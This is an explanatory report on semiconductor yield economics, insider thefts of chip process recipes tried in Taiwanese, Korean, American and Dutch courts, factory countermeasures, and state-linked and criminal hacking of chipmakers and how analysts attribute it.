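Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip has to survive *n* steps, and each step leaves it intact with probability *p* regardless of the others, the expected yield is *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 steps, a 99.99 percent chance of success at each step gives a yield of about 90 percent, while a 99.9 percent chance gives about 37 percent.

Processing a wafer costs almost the same however many of its chips work. Suppose it costs $20,000 and the wafer has room for 60 large AI processors. A factory with a 90 percent yield gets 54 good chips at about $370 each, while one with a 37 percent yield gets 22 at about $910 each. The second factory would lose money selling at a price that gave the first a modest profit, even though both use the same machines and circuit design.

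A single poor step can also lower yield a lot. If all 1,000 steps in a process succeed 99.99 percent of the time, yield is about 90 percent, but it falls to about 81 percent if one of them succeeds only 90 percent of the time. A thief who learns how to fix that step gains something valuable even without learning the details of the others.

In practice failures are not independent, and engineers usually work with defect density, the number of defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, yield is roughly e⁻ᴬᴰ, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the defect density. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, yield is about 90 percent for a chip of one square centimetre and about 45 percent for a chip of eight, which is close to the size of a large AI processor. Designers recover some of the loss by selling chips with their faulty sections switched off, but AI chips still depend unusually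 heavily on a clean process.

### Why an equipment maker wanted TSMC's data

The best-documented theft of a process recipe involved TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which the company was then preparing for mass production. (Such labels refer to a generation of technology and no longer give the size of any particular part of a chip.) The data went to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC machines for coating, etching and cleaning wafers.

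Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to supply the machine for each step. Before a foundry chooses a machine, it tests the candidates on real wafers, a process called qualification. The winner can sell many identical machines to each factory and is hard to displace, because changing machines would mean retuning the recipe. A supplier that knows the foundry's requirements and test results can adjust its machine to pass. According to TechNode's *TSMC 2nm leak case solved* (2025), the stolen documents covered tests of etching machines for mass production.

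Many people in the industry doubted at first that Tokyo Electron had a motive. TSMC was its most important customer, and *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reported that Tokyo Electron already had access to its customers' ten-year technology plans. These reasons for doubt apply much less to a single employee trying to win orders. The judge, Chang Ming-huang, said the main defendant had primarily wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026).

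### How serving engineers supplied it

The main defendant was Chen Li-ming, who had worked on yield at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues for confidential files. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, which draws on the court's summary of the facts, reports that the first meeting took place in a visitors' meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu Ping-chun, an engineer, opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on a work laptop, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screen with a phone.

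In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, used the same method at home, connecting to TSMC's network and letting Chen Li-ming photograph a file. Other sessions took place in a Japanese-style pub in Hsinchu, at Wu's home and at a TSMC packaging plant in Tainan, according to United Daily News' *台積電洩密案*.

A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, supplied the most sensitive material. Beginning in May 2024, he used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open the company's database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which TSMC plans to introduce after its 2-nanometre generation. Some reports, including Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026), mistakenly call it 14-nanometre technology, which is about a decade old. The error probably comes from Taiwan's official list of protected technologies,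 which covers processes below 14 nanometres.

TSMC's monitoring eventually recorded the engineers' unusual access to confidential files. After an internal investigation, the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, almost two years after the first photographs. Investigators carried out searches and interviews between 25 and 28 July, and a court ordered Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko to be detained.

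Both Chens appear to have tried to destroy evidence. In an order extending their detention, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026) noted that Chen Li-ming had deleted chat messages. Chen Wei-chieh had replaced his phone and had his work computer scrapped soon after learning that the others were under investigation. TSMC's account logs, messages and copies of the photographs survived, so prosecutors did not need the missing devices to show who had opened what.

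### The National Security Act

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect trade secrets in what it calls national core key technologies. These technologies include manufacturing technology for chips below 14 nanometres and the related gases, chemicals and equipment. Taking such a secret for a foreign state, or for a body it controls, carries five to 12 years in prison. Taking one intending to use it outside Taiwan is a separate offence that carries three to ten years.

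Prosecutors in this case used the second offence, which does not require proof that any government would benefit. It was enough that the equipment Chen Li-ming wanted to improve belonged to a Japanese group, even though he worked in Taiwan. The American espionage case against Linwei Ding failed, but under a law like Taiwan's, prosecutors would only have had to prove that he intended to use Google's secrets in China.

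The defendants also faced charges under Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act and its computer misuse laws. Prosecutors originally sought 14 years in prison for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko, and some early reports gave these as the sentences. In December 2025 prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan itself, under a rule that makes an employer liable unless it did its utmost to prevent the crime. In January 2026 they added charges over the 14-angstrom files and the destruction of evidence.

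### The judgment of 27 April 2026

News reports disagree about which company employed the defendants, and one headline describes them as former Tokyo Electron staff. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) follows the court's account, in which Wu, Ko and Chen Wei-chieh all worked at TSMC when they committed the offences.

| Defendant | Employer at the time | Role | Sentence |
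|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Tokyo Electron Taiwan, formerly TSMC | Requested and photographed files | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC | Sent 14-angstrom files | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC | Opened files to photograph | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC | Opened files to photograph | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted the images | 10 months, suspended for 3 years |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | – | Failed to supervise its employee | NT$150 million fine, suspended for 3 years |

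The engineers' sentences differed largely because of how they behaved after the offences. Wu and Ko confessed, and TSMC forgave them in writing. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the files but denied breaking the National Security Act, and TSMC did not forgive him. Chen Li-ming received the longest term because he took part in all five offences, although the court did not punish him for the one involving the 14-angstrom files, since he had identified Chen Wei-chieh as their source.

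Tokyo Electron Taiwan will not have to pay the fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) if, within a year of the judgment becoming final, it pays TSMC NT$100 million in compensation and the treasury another NT$50 million. These payments are conditions of the fine's suspension, though some reports describe them as a separate order. The court gave the subsidiary credit for its cooperation, its new preventive measures and the settlement that it and its parent had reached with TSMC.

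Tokyo Electron says the ruling found neither "any organizational involvement" by the group nor "any external leakage" of the information, meaning leakage outside Tokyo Electron, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026). TSMC agreed that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwan subsidiary. The secrets had still left TSMC, and investigators found some of them in the subsidiary's cloud storage, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

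Lu's conviction also complicates the company's account, because it shows that at least one manager knew about the theft and tried to hide it. Lu, a senior marketing manager, learned that Chen Li-ming was getting files from TSMC and deleted the images in June 2025, before TSMC complained to the authorities. The files then reappeared, and nobody has explained why. Lu told the company, which informed investigators. None of this proves that Tokyo Electron ordered the theft.

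The convictions are now final. Wu, Ko and the company did not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*) and later upheld Lu's sentence.

### Lo Wei-jen and Intel

TSMC's dispute with Lo Wei-jen, one of its most senior former executives, is much less settled. Lo helped develop several generations of TSMC's technology during his 21 years there, retired in July 2025 and joined its competitor Intel by late October. According to TSMC, when its general counsel asked about his plans in an exit interview, Lo said he would join an academic institution.

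TSMC sued Lo on 25 November 2025, accusing him of breaking a non-compete agreement and misusing trade secrets. According to Thubron's *TSMC sues former VP for allegedly taking trade secrets to Intel*, the company argued there was a "high probability" Lo would disclose its secrets, citing his access to unreleased technology, his continued contact with research staff in 2024 and 2025, and his rapid move to Intel. These facts are stronger evidence that he might disclose secrets than that he copied any. They may still be enough for the non-compete claim, because Taiwan, unlike California, enforces such agreements within limits.

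Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation under the National Security Act and searched Lo's homes in Taipei and Hsinchu. Thubron reports in *Former TSMC exec who left for Intel has homes raided, devices seized* that they took computers and USB drives, and that a court allowed them to seize his shares and property. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that the company saw no merit in the allegations.

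Prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026, and no indictment or court ruling against Lo is publicly known. Most recently, in July 2026, Chen and Tao (2026) reported in *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」* that Taiwan's economics ministry had confirmed the suspension of his honorary title at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory, but the suspension does not establish whether he took anything.

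### South Korean memory technology in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix lead the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Manufacturers also stack DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, had little experience with DRAM when it started. South Korean prosecutors say it made DRAM by hiring Samsung engineers and using the information they brought with them.

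In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim at first instance to seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won (about $140,000) for his part in passing Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT. The court also convicted a former employee of one of Samsung's equipment suppliers.

In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including a former Samsung executive, over the next generation of the technology. They say one researcher copied the details of several hundred process steps into a notebook by hand before leaving for CXMT. Handwriting is slower than using a camera or a USB drive but less risky, and it is practical because a recipe consists largely of numbers. According to prosecutors, Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the process. They also allege that CXMT's engineers adapted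 the copied settings to its own machines, and that CXMT obtained SK Hynix technology through an SK Hynix supplier. The indictment does not prove these allegations, but Kim's first-instance conviction gives some independent support to the account of how CXMT began.

Other South Korean cases involve SK Hynix employees who planned to work for Huawei or its chip design business. One, a Chinese national, printed thousands of pages of technical documents in 2022 shortly before moving to Huawei. A trial court sentenced her to 18 months in 2024, and an appeal court raised the term to five years. In May 2025 prosecutors charged another former employee, who had worked for SK Hynix in China, with taking about 11,000 photographs of documents. Some covered methods of bonding chips together that manufacturers want to use in future high-bandwidth memory. Prosecutors say the employee removed confidentiality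 markings and company logos from some images.

The court cases establish how some of the information reached CXMT, but they provide much less evidence of how far it contributed to the company's progress. It is therefore harder to determine whether CXMT could have caught up as quickly without the copied recipes.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The Micron affair began with a similar plan to build a Chinese memory industry. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company founded in 2016, had money for a factory but no DRAM process. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop one. UMC had little recent experience with DRAM, so it hired people from the Taiwanese operations of Micron, the largest American memory maker. The hires included Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's business in Taiwan and later became president of Jinhua.

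One of the engineers who left Micron for UMC had copied more than 900 Micron files. According to the US Justice Department, UMC's IT staff noticed that new employees had Micron material. Managers then approved laptops that were not connected to UMC's network, which let the engineers open the files without alerting the IT staff again.

In 2018 American prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua and three individuals with conspiring to commit economic espionage. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to a lesser charge, receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, and agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help the prosecution. The Justice Department dropped the more serious charges against UMC.

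Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, acquitted it because the evidence did not prove that it had obtained or misused Micron's secrets. The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, which established that stolen material had reached UMC, the company developing the process. Convicting Jinhua, the customer, required proof of what it knew and received. Micron had settled its civil disputes with both companies before the acquittal.

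### ASML and the lithography thefts

Lithography prints a chip's pattern on a wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Light blurs and distorts features as small as those on a modern chip, so engineers use software to calculate an altered pattern that will print correctly. ASML's American subsidiary Brion writes this kind of software.

In 2014 former Brion employees founded XTAL, a competitor in California. ASML sued, and in November 2018 a jury found that XTAL had misappropriated its trade secrets and awarded $223 million. The evidence included large amounts of source code that employees had taken with them. XTAL filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. In May 2019 a judge entered a final judgment of $845 million, most of which ASML did not expect to collect.

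A Dutch newspaper, *Het Financieele Dagblad*, linked the theft to the Chinese government. ASML agreed that some of the people involved were Chinese nationals but denied a national conspiracy, and said XTAL had meant to sell to an existing customer in South Korea. ASML did business in China, so it had a reason to play down the connection. Its denial became less reassuring when it later said that Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company connected to XTAL, was selling products in China that might infringe its rights. The American judgment establishes that XTAL stole the secrets, but not that a state directed the theft.

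ASML also disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, though it did not consider the loss material to its business. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer, who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison for sharing information about chip production with a contact in Russia. The court convicted him of breaking sanctions on Russia, which cover technical assistance, so prosecutors did not have to show that ASML had lost sales or that a competitor had used its files.

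### Hiring, suppliers and intermediary companies

Buyers in these cases obtained secrets, or allegedly did, by hiring a team, asking through a supplier, or using another company as an intermediary. Several cases combine these methods.

Stolen documents may not show a company how to adapt a recipe to its own machines, but a hired team of engineers who helped develop the recipe will know which settings to change first. Hiring is also legal in itself, and without copied files, theft is as hard to prove in chipmaking as it is among AI companies. The notebook in the CXMT case would therefore be important evidence, because a general memory of how DRAM works does not include hundreds of precise settings.

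Job talks with a recruiter can lead an engineer to steal files without being asked, if he expects a new employer to value them. In 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a senior engineer at the memory maker Nanya who had been discussing jobs with a Chinese headhunting company over WeChat. United Daily News' *台積電翻版！南亞科工程師為帶槍投靠 偷拍機密製程技術遭訴* reports that he allegedly photographed process documents in March and April, after handing in his notice, in the hope of a well-paid job.

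A supplier has a good excuse for asking about a factory's process, because its engineers need to understand a step to make their machine perform it, and they talk to the factory's engineers every day. Chen Li-ming could present a request to former colleagues as part of an existing business relationship. A leak to a supplier does less damage if the supplier does not make chips, as TSMC acknowledged when it said Tokyo Electron Taiwan was not a competitor. But the supplier also sells to the foundry's rivals, and a machine tuned with one customer's data could give another customer some of the benefit. The judgment did not find that this had happened.

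An intermediary company can put distance between the thief and the eventual user. Whatever Jinhua's purpose in using UMC as a contractor, prosecutors could prove that stolen files had reached UMC but could not convict Jinhua. Taiwanese prosecutors described a more deliberate plan in July 2026, when they charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*, he had conspired with a man from Hong Kong to set up a company in China called CSMAC, nominally to analyse semiconductor materials.

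AFP's *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China* adds that the pair allegedly meant to recruit Taiwanese engineers, who would return to work in Taiwan's chip industry and send technology back. Prosecutors say the deputy manager took the documents to prove his expertise to Chinese investors, and they are seeking a seven-year prison sentence. TSMC recovered all the documents and the other man has died, so the trial will depend on what the deputy manager intended. The case is Taiwan's first prosecution over an alleged plan to use core chip secrets in China, and no court has ruled on it yet.

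### What factories do about it

Chip factories commonly ban private phones and cameras from sensitive areas and search people at the gate. The Nanya engineer allegedly got a small action camera past security three times by hiding it in a pile of snacks. He then logged in with his own account overnight and photographed the screen. Nanya's security staff later found unusual wireless signals and matched them with door records and computer logs. No single record would have shown much, because the engineer was allowed to be in the office and open the files. Prosecutors say investigators seized the images before they reached anyone else.

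Gate searches don't protect files that employees can open elsewhere. TSMC had told a court in another case that it strictly controlled remote connections to its network, yet Ko could show Chen Li-ming a confidential file at home. A factory can restrict its most sensitive recipes to fixed terminals inside a controlled room. Engineers would then have to travel to the site when a machine fails at night, and every hour of lost production is expensive, so restricting a few critical settings is more practical than restricting everything.

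Access logs were the most effective control in these cases, but they worked late. TSMC took almost two years to report the theft, and because Chen Wei-chieh used a colleague's password, the logs would have recorded the colleague as the user. Requiring a physical security key as well as a password makes it much harder to use someone else's account. Companies can also display the user's name and the time faintly across the screen, so that any photograph shows which account was in use. The 11,000 images in the SK Hynix case suggest a limit to this approach, because a thief with enough time can crop or edit out the marks.

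Dividing a recipe among teams reduces how much any one person can take. This suits chipmaking fairly well, since an etching specialist rarely needs the settings for every cleaning step. But the people who improve yield have to trace faults through the whole sequence, and Chen Li-ming had been one of them. Their access deserves closer monitoring than that of the much larger number of engineers who each see one machine.

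A foundry can share test results on its own premises, give each supplier only the figures for its machine and require a named manager to approve requests. Suppliers need their own controls as well. Tokyo Electron has promised stronger information management across the group, and the prospect of a corporate conviction gives other suppliers a reason to check where their sales staff get data. The fine alone is too small to give a company of Tokyo Electron's size that reason, but losing TSMC as a customer would cost far more.

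Chipmakers need to act faster when employees leave. After Lo joined Intel, TSMC told its suppliers not to give him confidential information and changed the code names of its advanced projects, according to unnamed sources whose account TrendForce (2025) relayed. New code names make it harder for a former executive to understand a stray remark or document, but they don't protect what he already knows. A non-compete agreement can only delay his use of that knowledge.

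## Hackers inside chip companies

A hacker who breaks into a chipmaker's network can copy many of the documents a disloyal engineer could take, without recruiting anyone or entering the country. But hackers don't know which of the company's millions of files matter, so they tend to stay in the network for months or years and spend much of that time learning what is stored where.

### The course of an espionage intrusion

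Intruders often enter with a real employee's password. They may find it among passwords stolen from another website, guess it, or send a phishing email, a deceptive message that leads the employee to a fake login page. Phishing emails can also carry attachments that secretly give the intruders control of the recipient's computer. Other intruders exploit software flaws, including zero-days, for which no fix exists when attackers first use them. Taiwan's National Security Bureau found that more than half of China's hacking operations against the island's critical infrastructure in 2025 exploited software or hardware flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike*.

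The first account that intruders break into rarely has access to the most valuable files. They use it to look for administrators' accounts, which can reach most of the network, and they set up other ways into the network in case someone closes the first. They then read emails and folder lists to find out which projects matter. Finally, they compress the files they want and move them out in small batches, often through the same cloud storage services that employees use. Security specialists call this last stage exfiltration.

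Because the intruders use real accounts, software that looks only for known malicious programs may miss them. Defenders are more likely to catch them by looking for unusual behaviour, such as a sales employee's account opening chip designs at night.

### Chimera at NXP

NXP, based in Eindhoven, makes chips for cars, phones and access cards. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that a group that security researchers call Chimera had been inside NXP's network from October 2017 to early 2020. Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?* summarises the investigation. The intruders got in with login details from earlier breaches at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook. They got past NXP's second login step by changing the phone numbers attached to the accounts. They came back every few weeks and took chip designs and employees' emails.

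NXP learned of the intrusion because the same group had also attacked the airline Transavia. The Dutch security company Fox-IT was investigating that break-in when it noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*.

NXP has confirmed that the hackers took intellectual property, but it has not said which designs. In its annual report for 2020, NXP told investors that it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems" in January 2020, and that it had suffered no material damage. NXP could have lost valuable designs without yet suffering material damage, since a competitor could take years to turn a stolen design into a product that takes sales from NXP. When Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group, published their findings in January 2021, they mentioned a European semiconductor company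 without naming it, so almost three more years passed before the public learned that NXP was the victim of a long espionage campaign.

Christo Butcher of Fox-IT told SC Media (*Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*) that the intruders his company investigates have usually been in a network for weeks or months, but this group had stayed in one for about three years. He advised companies to keep extensive records of network activity for as long as possible. A company that deletes its logs after a year can't reconstruct how a two-year intrusion began or what data the intruders took in the early months.

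### The intrusions at Taiwanese chip firms

The Taiwanese security company CyCraft had already found similar intrusions at chip companies in Hsinchu Science Park. It examined more than 30,000 computers in 2018 and 2019. Its *Chimera APT Threat Report* describes two of the victims in detail. The report doesn't name them, but both were among the world's leading companies in their markets.

At one company, hackers compromised 15 computers and six user accounts on 9 and 10 December 2019. CyCraft was already monitoring the network and found them quickly. The intruders had logged in remotely with a valid account, probably using a password from a separate breach.

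At the other company, the intruders stayed from 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019 and reached 24 computers. Employees noticed suspicious activity only during a network upgrade, when too little evidence remained to establish how the intruders had got in. Judging by their names, the stolen files included product plans, chip documents, source code and the software kits that customers use to program the chips.

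The intruders planted a master password in both networks. Employees' own passwords still worked, so nobody had an obvious reason to suspect anything. CyCraft sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in contrasting two days with 13 months, and two cases cannot show how much monitoring helps in general. It is more persuasive when it criticizes chipmakers for concentrating on protecting factory machinery, where an infection can halt production, even though designs and source code are mostly stored on office networks.

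### The phishing campaigns of 2025

The American security company Proofpoint, which filters its customers' email, had seen only sporadic Chinese targeting of the chip industry until 2025. Between March and June that year, it saw three groups that it considers Chinese state-sponsored send deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip companies and the people who study them. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* also describes an approach by a fourth group in October 2024. The names in the table are provisional labels for groups that Proofpoint has not watched for long.

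| Group | Date | Recipients | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury | October 2024 | Legal staff at a chip company | Harmless messages meant to start a conversation |
| UNK_SparkyCarp | March 2025 | A chip company it had also targeted in November 2024 | Warnings about account security |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May 2025 | Investment analysts who cover Taiwan's chip industry | A fictitious investment firm proposing to work together |
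| UNK_FistBump | May and June 2025 | Recruiters at chipmakers and their suppliers | Job applications from a supposed graduate student, sent from hijacked university accounts |

The pretexts were well chosen, because recruiters have to open documents from strangers and analysts often hear from firms they don't know. Analysts may know a good deal about factories' expansion plans, customers and technical problems, though they don't have process recipes. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, told The Japan Times (2025) that the hackers were pursuing organisations Proofpoint had never seen targeted before. Tom's Hardware reports that in June 2025 another China-linked group, Amoeba, sent phishing emails to a chemical company that supplies the chip industry.

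Proofpoint has strong evidence that the campaigns took place. It analysed the emails and the malicious programs, and it saw typing errors in one group's commands, which suggested that a person was entering them by hand. It did not identify any stolen designs. The rise in campaigns it detected may exaggerate the rise in spying, because Proofpoint sees only part of the world's email and many established Chinese groups had moved from phishing to other ways of breaking in.

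Taiwanese government figures are even harder to interpret. The National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on critical infrastructure in 2025, according to iTnews' *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025*. The bureau named the science parks that house the chip industry as prime targets. But its total includes attempts across nine sectors, including hospitals and banks, and automated probes can inflate such a count.

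### Lapsus$ at Nvidia and Samsung

Extortionists, unlike spies, have to tell the victim what they have taken. In February 2022 Lapsus$, a loosely organised gang that included teenagers, broke into Nvidia and said it had copied a terabyte of data. The gang published some of the data, including source code for graphics software and login data for more than 71,000 employee accounts. It demanded that Nvidia remove a restriction on cryptocurrency mining from some graphics cards, and later that Nvidia publish the code of its drivers, the programs that let an operating system control the cards.

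Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had stolen employees' login details and some proprietary information. Hardwareluxx's *Hack-Back erfolgt, aber nicht erfolgreich* relays a claim that Nvidia also broke into the gang's systems and encrypted the stolen data, but that the gang had a backup. The claim came from VX-Underground, a website that collects malicious software, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

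The next month Lapsus$ published about 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data. Samsung confirmed that the intruders had taken source code for its Galaxy phones, but said they had not taken personal information about customers or employees. It did not confirm any theft of chipmaking recipes. Lapsus$ later claimed to have breached Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies.

The Nvidia leak harmed people who had no connection to the company, because it included two code-signing certificates and their secret keys. A software maker uses such a key to sign its programs, so that a computer can check that they came from that company and that nobody has altered them. Within days criminals were signing malicious programs as Nvidia. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for some drivers, which have deep access to a computer. Nvidia could change its employees' passwords,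 but blocking everything signed with the old certificates risked disabling its own older drivers.

Leaking a stolen design makes it available to every competitor, whereas a spy may pass it to only one company. A leak may also end the design's legal protection as a trade secret. Large companies still have good reason not to use leaked code, since its owner could compare it with their products and sue them.

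### Break-ins and claims in 2026

In May 2026 Foxconn, which assembles electronics for Apple and many other companies, confirmed a cyberattack on several of its US factories. A gang called Nitrogen said it had taken 8 terabytes of data, including technical drawings related to Nvidia, Intel and Google. According to MacRumors' *Apple Project Files Allegedly Stolen in Foxconn Ransomware Attack* (2026), Foxconn did not answer questions about whether the attackers had taken customers' data, so the gang's claim to have chip companies' secrets is unconfirmed.

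The following month Tata Electronics, an Indian company that makes iPhones and is building a chip factory, disclosed that it had also been attacked. Researchers believe the attack may have exposed Apple's and Tesla's trade secrets, according to Semafor's *Apple vulnerable in Tata cyber breach*. In both cases the attackers may have reached a customer's secrets through its supplier, although a manufacturer usually receives only the information it needs for its part of the job.

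Two gangs also claimed to have data from Nvidia itself late in the year. The Gentlemen listed the company as a victim on 18 November and later published screenshots of what it said were specifications for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new data-centre platform. Nvidia said it was investigating a possible leak at another company and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. On 3 December Inc Ransom claimed to hold 650 gigabytes of Nvidia data from 2019 to 2026, and gave the company 21 days to respond. Nvidia's denial was a response to the November claim, though TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) presents it as an answer to both. Nvidia had not commented on Inc Ransom's claim by 4 December, according to Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026).

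The two gangs may have the same files. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that a researcher found references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier, in Inc Ransom's screenshots. Ingrasys belongs to Foxconn, so a leak from a supplier is plausible, but nobody has shown that the files came from the May attack. Criminals who want payment also have an incentive to present a supplier's documents as Nvidia's own secrets.

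These incidents are a poor measure of how much espionage took place in 2026. The security company CrowdStrike reported in June that hackers linked to China had been the greatest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to TechNews' *美研調：AI 熱潮下，科技業最大資安威脅來自中國相關駭客* (2026). Spies don't set public deadlines or post samples of stolen data, so a chipmaker hacked in 2026 may not find out for years.

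### How analysts attribute an intrusion

Investigators rarely see who is carrying out an intrusion. They first try to work out whether the same group carried out several intrusions by comparing the tools, servers, working hours and targets involved in each. Showing that the group works for a government is usually much harder.

In CyCraft's *Threat Attribution*, the company compared its Taiwanese cases with the European intrusions that Fox-IT and NCC Group had investigated. It found that 42 of 67 techniques matched, along with three identical files, and concluded with high confidence that Chimera was responsible for both sets. The number of matches sounds impressive, but its value depends on how many techniques two unrelated groups would share anyway. In terms of probability:

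odds of one group after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of the match if one group did both ÷ chance of the match if two groups did)

CyCraft does not say how many of the 67 techniques unrelated groups typically share. The 42 matches would be strong evidence if the usual overlap were ten, but very weak evidence if it were 35. Many of the techniques, such as logging in with a real employee's account, are extremely common. An unusual tool is better evidence, although CyCraft notes that hackers linked to China exchange tools and methods.

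Proofpoint treated UNK_FistBump as separate from APT41, a well-known Chinese state-sponsored group. UNK_FistBump used a malicious program that Proofpoint had previously seen only from APT41, and both groups had sent emails from hijacked Taiwanese university accounts. But UNK_FistBump's other software and its servers differed from APT41's usual choices.

A server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, because attackers can rent servers almost anywhere. UNK_DropPitch used a Russian hosting company, and Chimera used Google's cloud. Investigators learn more when an unusual server or digital certificate appears in several attacks. One of UNK_DropPitch's servers had a certificate that researchers had previously linked to Chinese state hackers, but Proofpoint could not tell whether the groups shared servers or only a malicious program that came with the certificate.

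Hackers' working hours can indicate their time zone. CyCraft placed both sets of intruders in UTC+8, which covers all of China but also Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia. Hackers can also work at night to mislead investigators, though that would be hard to sustain for two years.

The choice of targets suggests a Chinese state motive. China wants to make more of its own chips, and Chimera also took airline passenger records, which are more useful to an intelligence service than to a chipmaker. But a private competitor would want chip designs too. The reasoning can also become circular if analysts assign every doubtful theft of chip designs to China because it fits the pattern, since each new case then makes the pattern look stronger.

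Some hackers plant false clues. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code meant to resemble a North Korean group's work, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Some hackers are private contractors, so identifying them would not always prove that a state had ordered the theft. *Tall Tales* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a hacking group whose servers also appear in Proofpoint's research. The group probably specialises in getting into email accounts, and Citizen Lab thinks it may be a civilian contractor that leaves later work to others. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company, showed that such firms sell hacking services to Chinese security agencies. The firms sometimes choose a victim first and look for a government buyer afterwards.

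The evidence against Chimera is uneven. NXP has admitted the intrusion and the theft. Fox-IT and NCC Group had "moderate confidence" that one group carried out the intrusions they investigated, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*, but they did not say outright that a state was behind it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*, an AI-written summary of NRC's investigation, says the Dutch intelligence service AIVD also links the hackers to China. That evidence would be stronger if the AIVD published its reasons. Chinese sponsorship is likely, but no court has tested the claim.

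### Denials and American operations

China routinely denies involvement in hacking. Its officials usually add that China opposes all cyberattacks and is a major victim of them. The denials are weak evidence because a government would issue them whether or not it was responsible, but the claim to be a victim is partly true.

In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel used documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden to report on an operation called Shotgiant. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and designs chips. The NSA read executives' emails and copied product source code. It wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to learn how to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them.

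No court has examined the operation, and the US government did not formally admit it. Still, the evidence is better than for most intrusions, because it came from the intruder's own internal documents and not from matching tools or working hours to a suspect. The White House responded that the United States does not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive, but Huawei had still lost control of its source code. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover other spying.

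More recent Chinese accusations rest on weaker public evidence. In December 2024 China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, accused a US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, one researching advanced materials and the other working on smart energy and digital information. In a more detailed account the next month, CNCERT said the attackers had infected 276 computers at the materials organisation. It said they worked mainly during US Eastern daytime hours, from Monday to Friday, and stopped for American holidays.

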